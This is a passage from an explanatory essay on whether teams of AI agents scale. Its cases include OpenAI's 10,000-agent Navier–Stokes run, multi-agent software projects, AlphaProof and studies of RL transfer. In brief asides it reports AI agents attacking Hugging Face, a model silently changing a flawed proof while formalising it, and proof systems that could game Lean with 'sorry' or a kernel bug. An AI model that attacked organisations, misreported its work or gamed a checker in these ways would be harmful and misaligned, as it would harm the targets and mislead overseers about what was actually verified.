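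These teams may have been badly organised. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Harvard, argue that existing designs make agents read too much as the group grows, bury useful findings among poor ones, and break when one agent stops. Their system, ScaleMAS, works somewhat like a web search engine. Agents post short messages that cite earlier ones. A search returns only a few results, however many messages there are, and ranks a message higher if other agents have built on it. No agent has a fixed role, and an agent's messages remain available if it crashes.

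| Task, using Qwen3.5-9B | 1 agent | 16 agents |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Answering hard questions from web documents | 38.1% | 65.3% |
| Writing mathematical proofs in Lean | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| Finding planted contradictions in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% |

Qi and colleagues also ran separate agents and several other kinds of team. ScaleMAS did better on these tasks at every group size they compared, and they report that it kept improving with up to 128 agents. Teams that debated as peers, and teams in which every agent had to read a shared context, never found more than 7% of the contradictions. With a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet, and larger manuals, ScaleMAS went from 10.6% with one agent to 57.5% with eight.

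Better organisation can thus delay the point at which extra agents stop helping. But Qi and colleagues designed the contradiction task to reward agents for combining information, and more agents can read more of the manuals. Part of ScaleMAS's lead was also already there with a single agent, which used the store to keep its own notes. On software repair, a more familiar task, ScaleMAS's results levelled off after eight agents.

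The benefit of a coordinator also varies. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a coordinator helped on financial questions, but Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when a manager assigned the work. This may be because their agents could check their own solutions with a scoring program, so they didn't need a manager to catch mistakes, and a manager's plan may have kept them from following up on one another's discoveries.

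### Teams don't always save time

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares single agents with teams under the same deadlines, and the teams' lead grew when both had more time. If large teams mainly provided speed, one would expect a single agent to catch up given enough time. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, the team's lead grew from less than one percentage point after one hour to almost ten after eight hours, when the team scored 30.0% and the single agent 20.4%. On another set, FrontierSWE v2, the lead grew from 3.0 points after one hour to 4.7 after 20.

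The teams could use much more compute than the single agents because the tests equalised only time. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and it compared the best team setup it had observed with the best available single-agent setup. If that team setup scored well by chance, the comparison would exaggerate the team's advantage. The results still suggest that giving a single agent more time is not always a substitute for adding more agents.

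A team can also be slower than a single agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent and four or five helpers produced better software than one agent, but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead had to wait for the helpers. When the lead could continue its own work, the team took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long.

### Training agents to cooperate

Most of these experiments gave existing models a way to communicate, but OpenAI has also trained models to use one. Understanding AI describes several interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built systems that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. In June 2025 Brown compared AIs to cavemen, because they worked alone and had nothing like a civilisation to draw on. Attempts to make them cooperate hadn't worked very well, and he thought researchers were prescribing too much of the process.

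OpenAI now sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them. He says the training succeeded mainly because the models had become more general and powerful. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of them organised themselves into teams and divided up the work without being told to.

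Judging by Brown's account, experiments with models trained to work alone plausibly underestimate what later teams can do. We can't tell by how much, because he credits both cooperative training and better models, and the interviews, as Understanding AI describes them, include no test of the same model with and without that training. Cooperative training could also worsen groupthink, a concern Understanding AI raises, because agents that have learned to trust messages from other agents may accept a false one more readily.

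### Speed or ability?

Naam argues that using more agents mostly increases speed and adds little ability to solve harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of returns. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to even weaker returns, either logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount of output, or flatter.

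Anthropic's results support him, as does the fall in Wang and colleagues' scores beyond 64 agents. Park and colleagues' results don't, at least for very small teams. Their solve rate rose faster than the number of agents, from under 1% with one agent to 4.6% with three and 8.0% with five. They warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents, and their result depends on only a few games, but it shows that copies can sometimes add ability.

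Naam contrasts the experimental curves with the 2.6-fold gain per doubling of researchers that Chan and colleagues assume. The comparison is indirect because the economic models measure a rate of progress, while most of the experiments measure scores, many of which have a maximum. The packing program can never fill more than 100% of the rectangle, so its score has to level off, however many agents work on it. A flat score curve is a reason to doubt the 2.6-fold figure, but we can't use it to calculate the true figure.

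Toby Ord's estimate is closer to what the economists measure. Understanding AI reports that he puts λ, the parallelisation exponent from the economic models, between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that he considers this very similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, 100 agents would finish a task 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but would use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. This is compatible with Naam's view, because a team can be much faster than a single agent at the problems it can solve and no better at the others.

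Neither argument justifies a forecast for a million agents. The table compares Ord's range with a logarithmic curve that gives the same result as λ = 0.5 at one agent and at 100.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Logarithmic curve |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 28 |

A good experiment with ten agents could tell these particular curves apart, but it could not rule out a curve that follows λ = 0.7 up to 1,000 agents and then stops rising. The largest team in the experiments above had 128 agents, and a million is almost 8,000 times as many. Naam extends his comparison even further, from 100 agents to a billion, which is a factor of ten million. Brown says OpenAI doesn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as the 10,000 in its Navier–Stokes run, because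 it hasn't paid for a comparison.

The result would also depend on how the million agents were organised. Suppose a company divides them into 100,000 separate teams of ten and gives every team the same problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents could earn up to 16 points for breaking into a web browser. Teams of ten averaged 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten teams should score about 6.8 and the best of 100,000 about 9.4. Going from ten teams to 100,000 would therefore take 10,000 times as many agents and add fewer than three points to the best score. Giving the teams different problems could be far more useful, but only if there are that many problems worth working on and the teams can learn what the others have found.

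A λ measured today could also be too low for later teams. Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that better tools could let more researchers work at once, and today's measurement doesn't account for those tools.

Understanding AI gives Naam a different reply, arguing that faster AI research can lead to more capable models through the software feedback loop. If copies of today's model can do a year of research in four months, the company gets its better model eight months earlier. Park and colleagues' digit program is a small example of a task that would suit these copies, because it has a clear score and agents can improve it step by step.

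I think this reply is right, but it leaves out the size of the speed-up, which matters. Brown doesn't expect agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold improvement. By Ord's range, five to nine agents for every researcher's worth of work would be enough for a threefold improvement, so Brown presumably expects something other than the number of agents to limit progress. The wait for experiments to finish is an obvious possibility. Naam's objection would also remain if the next model needed a new idea that current models can't find, because more experiments on the old ideas would only show sooner that they had stopped working.

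## Large agent runs on real problems

The largest team in the experiments so far had 128 agents. Companies have run much larger groups on unsolved mathematics problems and on software that would take a team of engineers months to build. The results are often impressive, but it is hard to tell how much they depended on the number of agents, because companies rarely repeat an expensive run with fewer.

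### The question OpenAI's agents answered

The best-documented case is OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is acceleration, and the right side adds up the forces that cause it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time (a singularity, or blowup).

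The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, lists four statements that would settle the question. Under A and B, smooth flows last forever when no outside force acts. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down. A and C concern a fluid that fills infinite space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats in every direction. OpenAI says its system proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion and forms a vortex that gets narrower, longer and faster without limit, although the total energy stays finite.

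The solution needs the force, because a fluid at rest would otherwise stay at rest. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to work out which force would produce it, but that force normally blows up too. The agents had to find a flow in which the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and friction cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

OpenAI's system built on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of smooth flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, but the force they needed was not smooth. OpenAI's system removed that last obstacle for Navier–Stokes, which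 was a very hard step.

### How the run went

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and on some other problems, some of them easier. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

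The first success came on the Euler equations, where nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after OpenAI had launched the first agents. Those 88 hours include the work on Euler, so if the Euler agents were among the first to start, the main effort on Navier–Stokes lasted only about 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

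The Navier–Stokes effort produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. With 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages per agent, or one message for about every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents spent most of their effort on their own work.

People made several important decisions during the run:

- They chose the problems, and the rumour influenced both the choice and the timing.
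- They gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that some agents looked for a proof that flows stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown.
- After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on. The winning group received such prompts.
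- They replaced the model with a further trained version while the effort was under way.

A research director makes the same kinds of decisions about where to put people, when to drop a project and who should hear about whose results. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can direct research. The agents do seem to have supplied most of the new mathematics, since OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together.

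The rumour may also have helped by giving OpenAI reason to think that somebody had just solved the problem. Researchers usually don't know whether a problem is solvable with current methods, and they give up on many that are.

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved related problems with AI help. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on drafts that the pair kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal investigation ruled out any influence through training.

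### Has anyone checked the proof?

A computer has checked the Lean version, which leaves little doubt that each formal step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the one mathematicians care about, and to read the paper if they want to understand why the result is true. The paper is 166 pages long, and the Lean code has 616,000 lines. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

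In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof are not the same. To illustrate the danger, they used the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

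OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof also differs from the Lean version, although Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. One step uses the smoothness of one function to limit how rough another can be. To control m derivatives of the second function, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the first. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is slightly weaker. A bound involving pressure also has a different form in Lean and is proved with a different argument.

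According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The answer to the question is therefore better supported than its published explanation, which mathematicians were still trying to follow two months after the announcement.

The Clay institute has not made a final decision. On 11 September it said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Its rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

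On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup in the version with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. They did not include a numerical data file needed to check a key step, so outsiders could not yet verify the claim.

Outsiders do not always need months to certify a long proof. On the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day, although nobody had read the whole proof. For a company running thousands of copies of an AI, this means machine checking can keep up with a very large output even when human understanding falls far behind.

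### What did 10,000 copies add?

Noam Brown of OpenAI gives most of the credit to the new model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". OpenAI never tried the problem with 1,000 agents, so his figure is an informed judgement.

The Euler result gives it some support. A hundred agents worked on that problem for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes used 380,000 agent-hours even if they worked for only 38 hours. The same family of models therefore settled another famous question with about 1% of that effort. The larger group also started with the Euler solution, and without it 10,000 agents might have failed.

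But giving the copies 10% of the credit doesn't mean that OpenAI would have got 90% of the way without them. If the run needed both a strong model and many attempts, taking away either would have left OpenAI with no proof. Percentages of credit make more sense for contributions that add up than for ones that depend on each other.

A single agent would probably have taken much longer than 88 hours. At the average rate of 41 tokens a second estimated earlier, it would need about a century to write 130 billion tokens. But one agent might not have needed them all, since most presumably went into approaches that failed or repeated one another. If 10,000 agents are 100 to 630 times as fast as one, as Toby Ord's range implies, the same work would take a single agent between one and six years. This applies Ord's estimate to a different model and possibly to far larger teams than it fits, but it suggests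 that using many copies shortened the project from years to days.

It also assumes that a single agent would eventually have reached the same result. An agent that commits to a bad approach may stay with it however long it runs, and OpenAI deliberately had its groups explore different approaches. A few dozen agents with varied instructions might have been enough to avoid getting stuck this way, in which case the rest mainly made the work faster.

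Regardless of how much the copies contributed, OpenAI's system outperformed its makers in the difficulty of the problem it solved. The problem had been open for about 90 years, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's own mathematicians could have solved it in a week, or at all. The implications for other kinds of work depend on whether the skill carries over.

### A biology run without a proof checker

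In October 2026, a biology run with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of agents for 32 minutes. The run drew on more than 700 references, compared with 11 for a single agent, and experts preferred its reports 75% of the time.

Searching the scientific literature is easy to divide among agents, since one can read about a gene while another reads about a drug. A person would need weeks to read 700 papers with any care, so the agents are much faster. But the number of papers read is not evidence that the agents understood them or that most of the papers mattered, and a report with more references may look more convincing to an expert without being more accurate.

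The 75% figure is better evidence because it comes from people who know the field, but it measures the quality of a report, not whether its findings are true. Nobody has yet tested the findings in the laboratory, and those tests will take much longer than 32 minutes. If most of the proposed findings turn out to be false, using more agents will mainly have given the laboratory more work.

### Building software with many agents

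Software falls between mathematics and biology in how easily results can be checked. Tests can catch many mistakes quickly, but a program can pass all its tests and still be slow, unreliable or hard to maintain.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code in about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and passed about 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections Carlini tried.

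No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix. But compiling Linux was effectively one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

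Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files and left a random selection to the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to work, the agents' compiler must have mishandled something in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. The agents couldn't split up the work this way themselves. Carlini also wrote the tests and the program that kept the agents running, but the agents wrote the compiler.

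The compiler had serious defects. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own versions of two supporting tools were unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features, which suggests that the model was near its limit and that more copies would not have helped much.

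Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had attempted a larger project in January 2026, when hundreds of its agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor did not say how much the browser cost, but said it had used trillions of tokens in its experiments with long-running agents.

Cursor first gave all the agents the same role and a shared file in which they could reserve tasks. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also tended to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. The company got better results when it had some agents plan the work and others carry it out without talking to each other.

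The browser could display simple pages, though with visible faults. Programmers who examined the code soon after its release found that many versions did not compile. They also objected to the claim that the agents had built it from scratch, since it used existing libraries for some important parts. Much of the million lines of code may be a burden to whoever has to maintain it.

Developers have since used agents to reproduce software that already works. Cursor had them rebuild the database program SQLite, and in July 2026 agents helped move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Such projects suit large groups of agents unusually well because, unlike most research, they have a finished version to copy. The original program defines what the new one should do, so a team can run both on the same input and look for differences.

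### Dividing the work and checking the results

| Run | Agents | Time | Main check on the result |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | 50 hours | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours, including Euler | Lean |
| Biology reports | thousands | 32 minutes | Experts' preferences |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Test collections and GCC |
| Web browser | hundreds | about a week | Whether it compiled and displayed pages |

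The most reliable results came from the runs with the best checks, not the most agents. Sixteen agents with thorough tests produced a compiler that could build Linux, while hundreds of agents with weaker tests produced a browser that often did not compile. Browsers are also harder to build than basic compilers, so the tests can't fully explain the difference.

Lean may have helped less in finding the Navier–Stokes proof than in making people confident in it. The agents reached their solution before Astra began the 17-hour formalisation. They could run code and may have checked some steps, but for much of the 88 hours they probably had to judge unfinished arguments by reading them. If so, the model was already good at telling promising mathematics from bad without a perfect checker.

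The projects also divided the work differently. In the compiler project, agents could choose their own tasks until the tasks merged into one. Cursor needed planners much earlier. OpenAI split the agents by question and approach, then shared the best ideas between groups. In at least these three projects, people designed the arrangement or changed it when it stopped working. A company that wanted copies to replace its research team would need the copies to do this too.

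### Runs nobody hears about

Companies have little reason to publish a run in which 10,000 agents spent a week on a problem and found nothing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the published cases are typical or the best few out of hundreds.

OpenAI revealed more than most, including that over half of the 300 billion tokens its agents wrote went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The run solved one of the six Millennium problems open at the time. The other five are not clear failures, because OpenAI took agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising. In late October the company said a model had proved part of another Millennium problem by showing that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, have a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot yet count this as a success, because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private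 while five physicists consider it.

Apart from the biology run, these cases also lack a comparison with fewer agents. A proper test would give groups of different sizes the same model, instructions and total number of tokens, and repeat each run several times. Doing this for Navier–Stokes would be expensive even for OpenAI, at several million dollars a run.

Repeating the search on the Euler problem would cost much less. At $11 per agent-hour, one of the earlier estimates for Astra, 5,000 agent-hours would cost about $55,000, though OpenAI's internal model may cost more to run. OpenAI could repeat the search with one agent, 10 agents and 100, using a version of the model from before the solution became public and blocking access to the published proof. If 10 agents solved the problem as often as 100 with the same total number of tokens, the larger group's main advantage would be speed.

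## Whether automated proof solvers generalise

The best-verified of these large runs produced proofs that Lean could check, so they don't show whether the same systems can do research where no program can check the answer. That is doubtful for specialised proof solvers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which can only prove theorems. But the AI systems that now solve famous problems are mostly general-purpose models that also write software and essays. Training such models on problems with checkable answers raises their scores on some other tests, but the main experiments don't show whether it also improves their judgement about which research to do.

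### What Lean accepts and rejects

Here is a small theorem in Lean:

∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

It means that for any two statements P and Q, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A complete proof fits on one line:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

Here hp is a proof of P and hq is a proof of Q. The line takes the two proofs and returns them in the opposite order, as the theorem requires. If it returned ⟨hp, hq⟩, Lean would reject it, because that pair proves "P and Q" instead of "Q and P". A small core program, the kernel, checks every proof in this mechanical way, however long it is.

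People usually build proofs from commands called *tactics*. For this theorem, the tactic "intro P Q h" gives the name h to the assumption that P and Q are both true. Lean then displays what the user may assume and what remains to be proved, which here is Q ∧ P. The tactic "simp [h]" then uses h to finish the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps the user plans to fill later. AlphaProof's developers had to forbid it, because otherwise the system could have used it in place of any proof.

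Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether it means what the person who wrote it intended. Very occasionally, the kernel itself is wrong. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to a report of a bug that allowed a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from a false one, so an AI that exploited such a bug could appear to have proved anything. Even so, Lean is far more reliable than the software tests and AI judges that researchers use for other kinds of work.

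### How AlphaProof finds a proof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof works:

1. A person or a language model writes the problem in Lean.
2. A model with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof and suggests tactics to try next. It also estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
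3. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean. Some fail, and the others lead to new states, from which the search continues, starting with the most promising. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them.
4. When Lean confirms a proof, AlphaProof learns from it by reinforcement learning. Each tactic costs one point, so a proof with 12 steps in a row scores −12, and the model learns to prefer shorter proofs.
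5. For an especially hard problem, the system generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them while it works on the original.

The model first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in Lean proofs that people had written. It still needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the Lean version as written.

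Training on variants is an exception to the rule that copies don't learn lasting skills as they work. While AlphaProof works on a problem, its parameters change, and it gets better at problems of that kind. This is possible because Lean can check its proofs of the variants without human help.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

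AlphaProof had help with the parts of the job other than proving. Experts translated the problems into Lean. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property", and a general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then tried to prove the rest.

### What more copies of a prover can do

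AlphaProof can't plan an experiment, because it can only write Lean tactics. It also can't judge which questions matter. The closest it comes to evaluating a theorem is estimating how long the proof will be, so it rates an important theorem and a pointless one the same if their proofs are equally long.

Running more copies of such a system amounts to giving it more computing power. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helps on past Olympiad problems and problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students.

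| Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The system used 360,000 times as much compute in the last row as in the first, but solved only about twice as many problems. With training on variants, it still solved only 20.3% of Olympiad problems in combinatorics (counting and arranging things), compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Lean checks proofs equally well in all three, so a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that an AI will become good at a subject.

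A million copies of AlphaProof could work through a very long list of theorems, but someone else would have to choose them. AlphaProof works with a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians also invent new ones. Hubert and colleagues say that an AI's sense of what is interesting or beautiful in mathematics is an open research question.

### General-purpose models catch up

The objection was strongest when the best mathematical systems were built like AlphaProof. That changed at the 2025 Olympiad, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit, and people marked the proofs. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical proofs, but it did not need Lean.

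The company Harmonic announced that its specialised system Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, had also solved five problems. All three systems failed on the sixth, which was in combinatorics.

General models have since been used on research problems. *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate* (Shapira, 2026) discusses how an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős thought that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a grid, but the model found arrangements that do.

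| System | Best-known result | What else it can do | When it uses Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaProof | Three problems at the 2024 Olympiad | Nothing | At every step |
| Aristotle | Five problems at the 2025 Olympiad | Mainly mathematics | For its proofs |
| Google's and OpenAI's 2025 models | Five problems each at the 2025 Olympiad | Many kinds of work | Not at the Olympiad |
| OpenAI's 2026 internal model | Navier–Stokes | Many kinds of work | Mainly after finding a solution |

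General models now often use Lean to check mathematics that they or people have already worked out, as in the Navier–Stokes run. Shapira links to Anthropic's account of how Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people first proved in the 1990s.

Not everything these models produce comes with a Lean proof. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* that a sixteen-year-old using GPT-6.2 Astra had listed 168 mathematical results by 26 November 2026. Lean had verified the stated results of 87 and parts of another 38. Nobody seems to have confirmed the list independently. If it is accurate, almost half the results still depend at least partly on arguments that somebody has to read.

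It is therefore no longer true that systems with impressive proofs can do nothing else, but critics can still object that a model may be far better at the work its developers could score during training. General models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The question now is whether that practice helps with anything else.

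### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training two versions of a model on mathematics alone. Both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had little other training. The researchers trained one version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its own solutions reached the right answer. They trained the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. They then gave both versions 12 tests, only four of them in mathematics.

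| Average score | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(For the middle row, the paper gives the average after reinforcement learning as 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

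Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have helped with everything, while imitation badly damaged the model's everyday abilities. But about two thirds of the gain in the middle row comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A third version, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, scored 69.3 on that test. Perhaps the original model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, and any further training fixed this.

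The other improvements in that row are smaller. After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 on difficult science questions, from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming, and from 37.6 to 40.2 on medical questions. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics, expressed as a percentage. A value of 100 would mean that the two were equal. They report about 80 for the tests in the middle row. Without the planning test, the same formula gives about 15.

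Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred their mathematical skill more consistently than those trained by imitation. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because the models differed in many other ways, but it shows that the difference was not limited to one model.

The researchers suggest this is because a model in reinforcement learning practises on its own solutions, so training changes it less than copying another model's solutions would. They measured how far each version's choice of words had moved from the original model's, and the reinforcement-learning version's had moved much less. In mathematics, many of the words that changed were logical ones such as "but" and "so". The model may have learned to reconsider its steps, which would help in many subjects. Counting words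 is weak evidence for this, since a model can write "but" without having noticed a mistake.

A more basic limitation is that Huan and colleagues scored all 12 tests by accuracy, so the study shows transfer from one kind of checkable problem to others. None of the tests resembles choosing between two research projects. To test directly whether transfer extends to such choices, researchers could train a model only on mathematics and code, then ask experts to compare its research plans with the original model's without telling them which model wrote which.

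### New ability or better reliability?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, there may be little new skill to transfer. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argue roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the 2025 study in which training raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

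Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with several models and in mathematics, programming and problems about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it, when each version had 128 attempts. They also read the original model's correct answers to school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the 25 it had solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning, so it was not just guessing.

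By contrast, the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, and earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more search. AlphaProof also trained on a much larger scale. It practised on millions of problems for about 80,000 chip-days, whereas many of the models in Yue and colleagues' study trained on two fairly small sets of school and competition problems. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning first makes existing skills more reliable and adds new ones only after much more practice.

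Newer research also suggests that the result depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. The study of tool-using agents described earlier also found that training increased what the agents could achieve with repeated attempts.

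Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, but in Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation damaged the model's other abilities. Together, the studies suggest that imitation can add new skills but damage old ones, while reinforcement learning preserves old skills but may add few new ones. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, and developers of leading models combine the two methods and train on many other kinds of data.

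Reliability would also matter more in open-ended research than in mathematics. Suppose a model writes a good research plan once in 50 attempts. If nobody can recognise the good one quickly, the model is nearly useless as a planner, however many copies the company runs. If training makes half its plans good, a person can read two or three and probably find one worth trying. So training on checkable problems could be very useful even if it adds no new abilities, as long as the greater reliability carries over to planning.

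### Why judgement is hard to train

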